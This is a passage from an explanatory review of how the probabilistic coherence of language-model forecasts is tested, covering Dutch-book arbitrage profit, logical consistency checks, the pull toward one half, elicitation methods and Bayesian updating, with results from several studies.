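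One direction of de Finetti's theorem, that coherent probabilities allow no Dutch book, is easy to prove. If the stated probabilities come from some distribution, then every bet is fair under that distribution, and any combination of bets has an expected profit of zero. A Dutch book makes money in every world, so its expected profit would be positive, which is a contradiction.

For the other direction, suppose the list p lies outside the polytope. The polytope is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), so one can always draw a plane with p on one side and the whole polytope on the other. The coefficients of that plane are a set of stakes. Writing M_ij for the matrix entry for event i and world j, being on opposite sides means that, for every world j,

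Σ b_i M_ij > Σ b_i p_i

The left side is what the bets pay in world j and the right side is what they cost, so the bets make money in every world. Hess and Levine prove this direction with Farkas' lemma, a standard result about systems of linear inequalities.

### The largest guaranteed profit

A bettor who has found a Dutch book can double the profit by doubling every stake, so the profit means little without a limit on the stakes. Andrews and Sarkar limit their total size to 1 and define the arbitrage profit as

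max over stakes with Σ|b_i| ≤ 1 of [ min over worlds j of Σ b_i (M_ij − p_i) ]

This is a linear program that finds the largest number t such that some permitted set of stakes earns at least t in every world, with one linear constraint per world. Andrews notes that the computing time grows polynomially with the number of worlds and events. For rain and the train, the best stakes are one third on each bet, and the arbitrage profit is 0.20 / 3, or about 0.067.

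The same number also measures a distance. Andrews and Sarkar show that the arbitrage profit equals

min over distributions π of [ max over events i of |P_π(E_i) − p_i| ]

where P_π(E_i) is the probability of event i under π. In words, it is the greatest single adjustment needed to reach the nearest coherent list, where "nearest" means that this greatest adjustment is as small as possible.

The argument has three steps. First, the bettor's lowest profit in any world equals the lowest expected profit under any distribution over the worlds, because an average is never below its smallest term. Second, by the minimax theorem, the order of the two optimisations can be swapped, so that the bettor chooses bets after the distribution is fixed. Third, the bettor then does best by putting the whole stake on the event whose price is furthest from its probability, and earns the difference.

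In the example, lowering the probability of rain to 0.833 and of the late train to 0.733, and raising the probability of "both" to 0.567, makes the answers coherent. Each probability changes by 0.067, which equals the profit.

Andrews and Sarkar give a real example of a model forecasting a stock's return on the following day. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 (in standard deviations), 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. An arbitrageur buys a third of a unit of each narrow bin and sells a third of a unit of the wide one. The payouts cancel whatever the return is, and the difference in price leaves a sure profit of 0.0334 / 3, or 0.0111 per unit staked. Raising the probability of each narrow bin by the same 0.0111 and lowering that of the wide bin by 0.0111 removes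 the conflict.

For a question and its negation, the arbitrage profit is half the amount by which the sum of the two stated probabilities differs from 1. For example, a bettor could make a profit of 0.01 if the probabilities add up to 1.02.

### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar chose stock returns to keep the exercise realistic, since contracts on such events are common in prediction markets. They built the events from a few ranges of returns, so they knew exactly how the events were logically related. They drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, which gave 100 "stock-days". For each one, the model received the stock's previous 60 daily returns, scaled by their standard deviation, but not the stock's name. The next day's return could fall into one of four bins, with edges at −1, 0 and 1. Combining the bins gives 14 events that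 are neither impossible nor certain, and the researchers asked the model about each event in a separate session, as if the questions came from unconnected users.

About 345,500 of the study's 365,100 elicitations used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model released just before the sample period and so unlikely to have seen the outcomes in training. Its average arbitrage profit was 0.0021, equivalent to the probabilities of a question and its negation adding up to about 1.004. The profit varied considerably, reaching at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding can't explain profits of this size, because the models gave probabilities to four decimal places, and rounding at that precision can produce a profit of at most 0.00005.

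GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, which included several from the Claude Opus and GPT-5.6 families. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average arbitrage profit of 0.1994. That is about a hundred times the profit for GPT-OSS-120B and equivalent to a pair of probabilities adding up to 1.40. Brier scores varied far less, from 0.1966 to 0.2157, probably because a stock's next-day return is hard to predict. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in arbitrage profit but only 32 in Brier score.

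The two rankings mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some agreement is expected, because every incoherent list of probabilities has a coherent alternative with a better Brier score in every world, a result Hess and Levine cite. But the correlation comes from 15 models on one task, and general ability could drive both measures. Several of the models may also have been trained on text from after the sample period, which would make their Brier scores misleadingly good.

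Andrews and Sarkar also applied the method to a single day's return 2, 5 or 10 years ahead, assuming the stock was still listed. The average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, three to four times the next-day figure. Brier scores for these forecasts can't be computed until the dates arrive.

### Joint events

Questions that linked two stocks or two days made the answers less coherent. In the two-stock version, the model received both histories, and the questions covered the 14 events for each stock plus the 16 pairings of a bin for stock A with a bin for stock B.

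Pooling the two sets of single-stock answers adds no new conflicts. If there is a coherent list near the answers for A and another near the answers for B, treating the stocks as independent combines them into one coherent list, so the pooled profit is the larger of the two single-stock profits. The 16 joint events add constraints, since the probabilities of the four combinations that include a given bin for A must add up to the probability of that bin. Including the joint events raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the entire profit in the basic experiment. Joint events across two, three or four days had a similar effect.

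Adding events to a list can never lower the arbitrage profit, so part of this increase could come just from asking more questions. To check, Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight events, each with four single and four joint events. In the "linked" sets, the joint events completed the breakdown of one of the single events, while in the "dispersed" sets they were spread over several. Profit was higher in the linked sets, by 0.0010 for two stocks and by 0.0021 for two days.

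This rules out the number of questions as the explanation, but it doesn't show that the model handles linked questions worse. A linked set contains one more equation that the answers can violate. The model may make the same mistakes on the dispersed sets, but there is no equation to check them against.

### Wording, grouping and repetition

The remaining experiments kept the 14 next-day events but varied the prompt given to GPT-OSS-120B. Adding a count of how many of the 60 past returns fell in each bin made the answers more coherent. Instructing the model to count the returns itself, start from the proportions and then apply judgement made the answers much less coherent, even though proportions counted from the same 60 days are coherent by construction. Presumably the model miscounted or adjusted differently in each session. Naming the company raised incoherence slightly, and adding a news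 headline about it raised incoherence a lot.

Grouping the events had the clearest effect. Asking about an event and its complement together lowered the profit, but asking about two less closely related events together raised it. Asking about all 14 events at once reduced the profit almost to zero, to about the size of rounding error. The model can evidently produce coherent answers to these questions, but in separate sessions it has no access to its other answers and apparently doesn't work out the same four bin probabilities each time.

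The arbitrage profit from averaged answers can't exceed the average profit from the separate runs, so averaging could only lower the profit or leave it unchanged. Averaging five runs lowered it only modestly, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five. Random variation was therefore not the main cause of the incoherence.

Andrews and Sarkar also inserted short notes from the person requesting the forecast. In one, the requester mentioned having had coffee that morning, in another that their phone battery was at 70%, and in others they expressed fear or optimism about the stock. Most of the seven notes made the answers significantly less coherent, in the worst cases by about a factor of ten. The optimistic note had one of the two largest effects. The other came from a note in which the requester said, roughly, that they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%.

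The gut-feeling note is a questionable test because it puts "the probability" at 70% whatever the question is. A model asked about an event in one session and its complement in another therefore receives contradictory opinions. If it gives each opinion a little weight, its answers will add up to more than 1, even though it may have treated the evidence in each session sensibly. Any incoherence from the coffee and phone battery distractions can't be explained this way. Even after a tenfold increase, GPT-OSS-120B only reaches about 0.02, a tenth of what Mistral Small 3.2 reached without any distraction.

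All these experiments concern one model and one kind of forecast. Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that the ranking of the 15 models might change if the questions were asked differently.

### How much an arbitrage profit tells

The score depends on which events the tester asks about. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) looks for Dutch books in three kinds of questions: different descriptions of the same event, events nested inside one another, and an event with its complement. A model could do well on complements but give a different probability when an event is reworded, and a test without reworded questions would miss this. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if both models were asked the same questions, and a score of zero is weak evidence of coherence if few of the events are logically related.

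The profit from a Dutch book also depends on how the stakes are limited. *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (De Bona and Finger, 2014) shows that several measures computer scientists had proposed for inconsistent databases match measures philosophers had built from Dutch books. The philosophers' versions differ in how they restrict the bets. Kato, for instance, limits each stake instead of the total, so the profit corresponds to the sum of all the adjustments needed to make the probabilities coherent (weighted, in Kato's version) rather than the largest one.

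This choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model gives 0.55 to both a question and its negation, while another gives 0.12 to each of ten outcomes, exactly one of which must happen.

| Limit on stakes | Pair adding up to 1.10 | Ten outcomes adding up to 1.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Total stake at most 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Each stake at most 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Andrews and Sarkar's measure, in the first row, gives little weight to small errors spread over many answers. That seems reasonable if a user relies on one answer at a time, but less reasonable if a program adds up all ten.

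De Bona and Finger prove that no measure of incoherence can have all three of these desirable properties: the score is zero exactly when the answers are coherent, it changes only slightly when the answers change slightly, and it stays the same when one removes an answer that belongs to no *minimal* conflict. A conflict is minimal if dropping any one of its answers resolves it.

To see why, suppose a model gives 0.50 to "rain and a late train", 0.50 to "rain and a punctual train", and 0.80 to rain. The first two answers imply that rain is certain, so the three conflict and the score must be above zero. Now raise the first answer to 0.501. The first two now add up to more than 1, and theirs is the only minimal conflict, because the 0.80 is compatible with either of them alone. Under the third property, the 0.80 therefore can't affect the score. But then the score must be close to zero, because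 a tiny change would reconcile the first two answers, so a change of 0.001 has made the score jump. Arbitrage profit has the first two properties and so lacks the third, which means that an answer can add to the score even if it belongs to no minimal conflict.

A positive score also doesn't identify which answer is wrong. In the stock example, any of the three numbers could be wrong. Kato proves a general version of this for calibration. If the answers to a question and its negation add up to 1.19 on average, it is always possible that one set of answers is perfectly calibrated and the other contains all the error.

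The size of the profit can mislead too. In Kato's example, the minimum calibration error is 1/16 but the average arbitrage profit is 3/16, so reporting the profit as the degree of miscalibration would claim three times as much as can be proved from the answers. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates the largest sure loss from bets placed one after another as a model updates, and it also cautions that such a loss doesn't imply inaccurate predictions.

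A model can reliably get a low score by being dogmatic. If it is certain of a single world, its probabilities sit at a corner of the marginal polytope, where the arbitrage profit is zero. The profit is also zero for a model that ignores the stock's history and always gives each bin a probability of 0.25. Because perfectly coherent probabilities can still be terrible, Andrews proposes using the profit as a training penalty only alongside other signals.

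### Responses and beliefs

Arbitrage profit measures incoherence across a set of responses, but it is not obvious that those responses should agree. A language model can play many characters, and Andrews sees no clear reason why its answers as a cautious doctor should match its answers as an enthusiastic investor. He suggests fixing one role for each batch of questions. Andrews and Sarkar did this by telling the model every time that it was a probabilistic forecaster.

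Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, point out that a language model's built-in distribution is over strings of text, whereas a rational agent's degrees of belief concern what sentences mean. The probabilities of the strings "it will rain" and "it will not rain" add up to less than 1 whenever any other string has a positive probability. Two sentences with the same meaning can also have different probabilities. Asher and Bhar conclude that models that answer from such a distribution are bound to make logical errors and accept bad bets.

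This is a good reason not to treat raw string probabilities as betting prices. It applies less to the numbers in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, which the models wrote out when asked directly for probabilities. A model can write coherent numbers, such as 0.40 and 0.60, however it distributes probability over strings. GPT-OSS-120B's numbers were almost perfectly coherent when it saw all 14 events together. That result may not reveal an underlying opinion, because the model could have chosen four numbers on the spot and added them to get the rest.

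### The number of worlds

Andrews and Sarkar could solve their linear programs easily because the events were so closely related that they distinguished few possible worlds. The 14 next-day events all concern one return, so they distinguish only four. Two stocks give 16 worlds, and four days of one stock give 256.

Without such structure, the number of worlds grows much faster, because n propositions that don't restrict one another have 2ⁿ worlds. Fourteen such propositions would have 16,384 worlds, and fifty would have about a quadrillion. The linear program needs a constraint for each world, so an algorithm that is fast relative to the number of worlds can still be impractically slow when there are many propositions. Other methods can handle some large cases without listing every world, but the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

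## Checks on small groups of related questions

A tester can check a few questions at a time whose answers must satisfy a known equation or inequality, instead of searching all of a model's answers for a Dutch book. Each check takes little computation, because a question and its negation have only two possible worlds, and any number of questions about two propositions have at most four. The computation needed for a whole test then grows with the number of checks instead of the number of worlds.

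*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) credits this approach to Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), who argued that a tester can check whether a model's decisions are logically consistent even when nobody can tell whether they are correct. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo failed simple checks such as negation, even on one-sentence forecasting questions.

### The list of checks

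Paleka and colleagues use all of the checks below except partitions, which other researchers have added.

| Check | Questions | Coherent answers satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A; not A | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | A; A in other words | The two answers are equal |
| Monotonicity | A; B, where A implies B | P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| Conjunction bounds | A; B; A and B | max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)) |
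| Disjunction bounds | A; B; A or B | max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B)) |
| And-or | A; B; A and B; A or B | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) |
| Split disjunction | A; B but not A; A or B | P(A) + P(B but not A) = P(A or B) |
| Partition | Several outcomes, exactly one of which happens | The answers add up to 1 |
| Conditional | A; B given A; A and B | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
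| Chained conditional | A; B given A; C given A and B; all three | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(all three) |
| Total probability | A; B; A given B; A given not B | P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B) |

The inequalities are much easier to satisfy than the equations. If a model assigns a probability of 0.50 to rain and 0.40 to a late train, any probability from 0 to 0.40 for both passes the conjunction bounds. But if the model also assigns 0.60 to a late train given rain, the conditional check allows only 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30. Almost no forecaster satisfies an equation exactly, so testers have to decide how large a gap counts as a failure.

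### A pull toward one half

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events. Half concerned the weather on a random day in England in 2025 (such as "rainy" and "cold") and half concerned politics and society. Each model judged the single events and their combinations separately. The researchers then combined the answers into eight expressions that coherent answers make equal to zero, including

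Z₁ = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

Z₃ = P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

Psychologists had already found that when people answer such questions, expressions with as many plus signs as minus signs, like Z₁, average about zero. Those with one extra plus sign, like Z₃, average above zero, and those with two extra average about twice as high. All four models showed the same pattern. None was coherent, though the larger models deviated less.

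Zhu and Griffiths explain this with the *Bayesian Sampler*, a theory of human judgement. Suppose a person judges an event by imagining N cases and counting the x cases in which it happens. Because a few imagined cases are weak evidence, the person combines them with a prior, which works like adding β extra cases where the event happens and β where it doesn't. The judgement is (x + β) / (N + 2β), and if the event's underlying probability is θ, the average judgement is

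N/(N + 2β) × θ + β/(N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, the average judgement is 0.8θ + 0.1, where θ is the underlying probability, so 0.9 becomes 0.82 and 0.1 becomes 0.18. Because the underlying probabilities are coherent, they cancel in Z₃ and leave only the constants, which give 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1. In Z₁ the constants cancel too, so its average is zero. The theory also predicts that repeated judgements of the same event vary most when they are near one half, and the models' answers showed this pattern.

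Comparing A with not A can't detect this kind of bias, because the average judgements, 0.8θ + 0.1 and 0.8(1 − θ) + 0.1, add up to exactly 1. But the average judgements of three mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility would add up to 1.1, and those of ten would add up to 1.8.

The results are stronger evidence for the pull toward one half than for its cause. A rival theory, in which people reason correctly but with added noise, predicts the same qualitative pattern, and answering 0.5 to everything would also produce it. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian Sampler because they can rewrite next-word prediction as a form of Bayesian inference. This assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter, which they concede may not hold for individual tokens.

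Newer models do better on negation. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, found that GPT-5 followed the negation rule almost perfectly. It still sometimes committed a *conjunction fallacy*, giving "A and B" a higher probability than one of its parts, or gave "A or B" a lower probability than one of its parts. A uniform pull toward one half can't explain these errors on its own, because it never reverses the order of two probabilities.

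### Do consistent forecasters forecast better?

Paleka and colleagues tested whether these checks could serve as a proxy for accuracy before the outcomes are known. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated another 1,000 from news articles. All the questions had known answers, but the events happened after the models' training data ended.

GPT-4o then wrote the related questions. For a pair of events P and Q, it might write "P and Q", "P or Q" or "Q given P". Random pairs often produce strange questions, such as whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%. So a language model rated 2,000 possible combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the top 200 for each check. Another model call rejected groups whose questions did not have the intended logical relation. Each forecaster then answered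 every question separately.

The researchers scored each group of answers in two ways. The first is a guaranteed profit, like the one Andrews and Sarkar use, but the prices move as the bettor trades. Moving the price of a proposition from *old* to *new* earns ln(new/old) if the proposition is true, and ln((1 − new)/(1 − old)) if it is false. For example, suppose a model gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. The second answer implies 0.4 for the event. The bettor moves both prices to about 0.45, which is the average of 0.5 and 0.4 in log-odds. If the event happens, the profit is

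ln(0.45/0.5) + ln(0.45/0.4) ≈ 0.01

and it is the same if the event doesn't happen. In general, answers p and q to a question and its negation give a profit of

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This measure is stricter for probabilities near 0 or 1. The answers 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to a total that is off from 1 by 0.1, but the profit is 0.057, more than five times as large. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is at least 0.01.

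The second score, which they call frequentist, treats the forecaster as if it estimated each probability by simulating the world a limited number of times. Such estimates would vary by chance, most of all near one half. The score is the number of standard deviations by which the answers miss the identity. For negation, it is proportional to

|p + q − 1| / √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))

Both scores rise gradually as the gap grows, so a forecaster that gives 48% on one run and 50% on the next is hardly penalised.

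The table shows how each score correlated with the forecasters' Brier scores. A positive correlation means that the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Profit, forecasting sites | Profit, news | Frequentist, forecasting sites | Frequentist, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Conjunction bounds | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
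| Split disjunction | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Monotonicity | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Disjunction bounds | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The conditional checks did best on both sets of questions. One reason may be that they are harder to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster that always answers 0.5 passes the negation, paraphrase and total probability checks, but it fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

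These correlations are uncertain. The plots of the combined scores contain only 14 forecasters for one set of questions and 12 for the other, and several are the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning. With so few, a correlation must be above roughly 0.55 for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and many entries in the table are below that. General ability also affects both consistency and accuracy. Paleka and colleagues correlated Brier scores with error rates on a college-level knowledge test and got 0.55 and 0.38, so the combined checks correlated somewhat more strongly with Brier scores than a general measure of ability did. But when the researchers edited one model's forecasts to satisfy some of the checks, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

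Even the reasoning models of the time often failed these checks. On questions from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of negation checks, 56% of paraphrase checks and 24% of checks on conjunction bounds. The researchers also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in or before 2028, so that testers can score long-range forecasts before the outcomes are known.

A more recent forecaster has similar problems. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with web search on questions from ForecastBench. Before any correction, its squared error on negation pairs was 0.047, equivalent to a sum that misses 1 by about 0.22. For partitions into three or more outcomes, it was 0.224, equivalent to a miss of about 0.47. GPT-5, by contrast, had near-perfect negation scores. Separate web searches are a likelier cause of this gap than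 the slight difference between the models, because each question starts its own search and the forecaster may answer a question and its negation from different evidence.

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, found much better results on their forecasting benchmark, where most models did very well on checks of mutually exclusive outcomes and of outcomes that imply one another. Those checks compare outcomes of the same event, which a model probably considers together. Andrews and Sarkar's model was also almost perfectly coherent when it saw all the events at once.

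### Answers that depend on something unstated

All the relations so far are between propositions named in the questions. In October 2026, Potash published a test of seven recent models that uses a harder version of the law of total probability, in which the model has to work out an intermediate fact from evidence.

In one example, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. The model sees how often each source's past reports were correct, and it knows that careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. It does not know which kind of source the Vigoum Gazette is. The Gazette reports that the plant will stay open. The correct probabilities are:

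- the Gazette is careful: 0.258
- the plant closes, given that the Gazette is careful: 0.114
- the plant closes, given that the Gazette is careless: 0.374

The law of total probability gives the chance of closure as 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for the chance of closure directly in one session and for each of the probabilities in this formula in separate sessions. The *residual* is the log-odds of the direct answer minus the log-odds of the answer calculated from the formula.

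Other items asked which of three faults a machine had, or whether a claim combining several linked statements about invented companies and people was true. Most types of item came in two versions, one with every probability stated and one with descriptions such as "usually" or "most sources are careful".

A residual can come from two different problems. A model may respond erratically to wording, or its judgements may conflict however the tester phrases the questions. To separate them, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. If the residuals for an item are −0.3, 0 and 0.3, they average to zero and the problem is noise. If they are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the conflict persists. Averaging three wordings leaves a third of the noise variance, so the persistent residual is

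√(average squared item mean − noise variance / 3)

The results, in log-odds except for the last two columns, were:

| Model | Mean residual | Persistent residual | Rewording noise | Correlation with error | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 16,900 |
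| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 1,100 |

The best two models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, and Haiku was off by about 6. The persistent residual was distinguishable from zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. (It can exceed the mean residual because it gives more weight to a few large conflicts and covers fewer items.)

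GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual, but GLM's appears to be mostly noise, which averaging several answers would reduce, while Gemini's persists. This difference is uncertain because their 95% intervals overlap (0 to 0.25 for GLM and 0.10 to 0.40 for Gemini). Most of the persistent conflict varied in direction from item to item, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not remove it.

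The models had little trouble with simple arithmetic or with vague words. When the fault and source questions included every number, no model's mean residual exceeded 0.055 on either type. Haiku's mean residual was 0.110 on the verbal versions of the fault questions, but 0.798 on the verbal versions of the linked claims. Every model's probabilities for the possible intermediate facts added up to almost exactly 1, so a test that checked only those sums would have missed the problem with the linked claims.

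The direct answer's error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the residual was above 0.5 as when the residual was at most 0.1. In the cases above 0.5, the assembled answer was usually closer to the truth for Gemini, while the direct answer was usually closer for Haiku and DeepSeek.

Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. The two most coherent models reasoned least, but they differ from the others in many ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within a model. The wording that produced more reasoning did not produce smaller residuals. This doesn't rule out an effect of reasoning, because the amount of reasoning may not have varied much between wordings. Potash also ran the same prompts at different effort settings, but compared only the number of reasoning tokens, not coherence.

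These results come from a single-author preprint that used 90 items for the main comparison and only 57 for the noise estimates. The broad difference between the best and worst models seems fairly secure, but the exact order in the middle of the table does not.

### Native, first-token and written probabilities

How a tester obtains the probabilities can matter as much as which model is tested. Li, He and Li compared three kinds of probability in *Beyond Calibration* (September 2026). The first, which they call *native*, is the probability that the commercial decision model Jev returns as its normal output. They took the other two from Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, using the probability of "yes" as the first token and a probability that the model wrote out.

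The test used 160 texts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. For example, a hypothesis may follow from a passage, contradict it, or do neither. The researchers asked separately whether each label applied and whether it did not. The average distance of the two answers from a total of 1 was:

| Probability | System | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Native | Jev | 0.064 |
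| Written out | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.122 |
| First token | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.293 |

The first-token method gave "no" as the more likely answer to both questions in 196 of 480 pairs. For the label "entailment" (the hypothesis follows), it gave an average probability of 0.11 to "the label is entailment" and 0.42 to "the label is not entailment", which add up to only 0.53. The written probabilities added up to slightly more than 1 on average. Both rows come from the same model, so much of the incoherence must come from the elicitation method.

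The comparison with Jev is harder to interpret because the system changes along with the method, and Qwen ran with its reasoning switched off. It therefore doesn't show that native probabilities are more coherent in general. Li and colleagues did rule out one explanation, that Jev deviates less only because it gives more extreme answers, which leave less room for a gap. On pairs where the two systems gave similar probabilities to the first question, Jev's deviation was 0.028 and the first-token deviation was 0.257.

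Jev did worse on larger groups. It gave each of the three labels 0.38 on average, where coherence requires one third, so their total was 0.14 too high. A pull toward one half would explain this. It would also explain Jev's average of 0.62 on questions of the form "is it one of the other two labels?". But the same pull should give 0.62 for "the label is not X", and there Jev averaged 0.67, almost exactly the two thirds that coherence requires.

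Putting all ten questions about a text into one request did not make Jev's answers more coherent. Andrews and Sarkar found that grouping questions did make GPT-OSS-120B's answers more coherent, so testers can't assume that it will help every system.

### What a pass or a failure shows

A failed check proves that at least one answer is wrong only if the questions have the intended relation, which can be hard to ensure. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a question about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars. The deadline in its title is "before 2030", but its detailed criteria allow until 31 December 2030. If a program writes the negation from the title alone, the correct probabilities of the two questions may not add up to 1. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by stating in every question that exactly one of the three labels applies.

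A small failure may also come only from variation between runs. Jev gave slightly different answers when sent the same request twice, and noise of that size would by itself cause a negation gap of about 0.013. The actual gap was five times as large. Rewording is a bigger concern. Jev's answers to "not X" and "one of the other two labels" differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as the negation gap, so some of the apparent failure to handle negation may be a general sensitivity to phrasing. Drawing more samples doesn't necessarily reduce this sensitivity. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that with more samples, calibration error fell but conflicts between paraphrases increased.

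Passing is weaker evidence, because coherent answers can still be wrong. In Potash's test, even answers with a residual of at most 0.1 were off by 0.21 to 0.41 log-odds on average, or roughly 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%. (Part of that error reflects how the models translated words like "usually" into numbers.)

The elicitation method can also hide failures. Matta and colleagues found that stated confidence and token-based scores clustered near 1, which made them look consistent. An estimator with a wider range of scores revealed monotonicity violations in 31% of cases.

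Answers can pass every check on small groups and still conflict as a whole. Suppose a model gives 0.45 to each of three mutually exclusive outcomes and 0.55 to each negation. Each outcome and its negation add up to 1, and any two outcomes add up to 0.90, so these checks find no error. But all three outcomes add up to 1.35, which is impossible because the total cannot exceed 1. The pairwise results in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) have this limit. The researchers used probes on 12 models to estimate probabilities for pairs of statements and for one statement given the other, and found that most pairs needed only small adjustments to become coherent. But a single joint distribution may still not fit all the statements at once, because each pair can have its own.

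## Coherence as evidence arrives

The rules of probability constrain both a forecaster's initial probabilities and how they change with new evidence. Bayes' rule determines how much each probability should change. It also implies that a coherent forecaster cannot expect its probability to rise or fall on average.

### How far a probability should move

In log-odds, Bayes' rule is an addition. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

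log-odds(H given E) = log-odds(H) + ln(P(E given H) / P(E given not H))

The last term is the *log likelihood ratio*, which compares how strongly H and its negation predicted the evidence. Ana's late train added ln 3 = 1.10 to the log-odds of rain, taking its probability from 0.50 to 0.75. Suppose a colleague then walks in with a wet umbrella, which is four times as likely in rain. That adds ln 4 = 1.39, for a total of 2.48 and a probability of 0.92. (The simple sum assumes that the umbrella and the train are related only through the weather.)

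Before Ana hears about the train, she can work out what she will believe in either case. There is a 0.40 chance that it is late, which would take rain to 0.75, and a 0.60 chance that it is on time, which would take rain to 1/3. Her expected future probability is

0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 1/3 = 0.50

The *martingale property* is the rule that the expected value of tomorrow's probability, given everything known today, equals today's probability.

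Now suppose a model also starts at 0.50 for rain and 0.40 for a late train, but its probability of rain rises to 0.75 if the train is late and falls only to 0.45 if it is on time. Its expected future probability of rain is then 0.57, which is 0.07 above its current one. A bettor can make a certain profit by buying one bet on rain at 0.50, selling 0.3 of a bet on a late train at 0.40, and selling the rain bet back once the train's status is known. If the train is late, the bettor gains 0.25 on rain and loses 0.18 on the train. If it is on time, the bettor loses 0.05 on rain and gains 0.12 on the train, so the profit is 0.07 either way.

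The property concerns averages, so a probability can fall for a long time without violating it. The probability that a volcano will erupt by the end of the year should fall a little on every quiet day, to balance the chance that an eruption would raise it to 1.

It also limits how much a probability should move. If p₀ is the current probability and p₁ the next one, the martingale property gives

E[(p₁ − p₀)²] = p₀(1 − p₀) − E[p₁(1 − p₁)]

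The left side is the expected squared movement, and the right side is the expected fall in uncertainty. Both are 0.042 for Ana. A forecaster is overreacting if their probabilities move more than their uncertainty falls. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies this test to reasoning models and also regresses each update on the belief before it. A positive slope would indicate entrenchment, in which high probabilities move higher and low ones lower, but the results ruled this out. Beliefs moved most at the first step, which suggests that the first data overwrote most of the models' earlier beliefs.

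### Comparing an update with the model's own numbers

A tester can ask a model for its prior, its likelihoods and its posterior in separate sessions, then check whether the first two imply the third. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues did this in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) with pretrained models, which had learned only to continue text. In their example, the prior is the probability of "Jane Austen" after "My favourite author is". The likelihood is the probability of "character-driven narratives" after the speaker has named Austen and begun "I prefer reading". The posterior is the probability of "Jane Austen" when the remark about reading comes first.

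The researchers compared authors (or other classes) in pairs, so the expected update is the pair's log likelihood ratio and the observed update is the change in its log-odds. Their *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* (BCC) is the correlation between expected and observed updates over 6,460 combinations of pair, evidence and conversation history, in ten categories. The table compares a small and a large model from each family.

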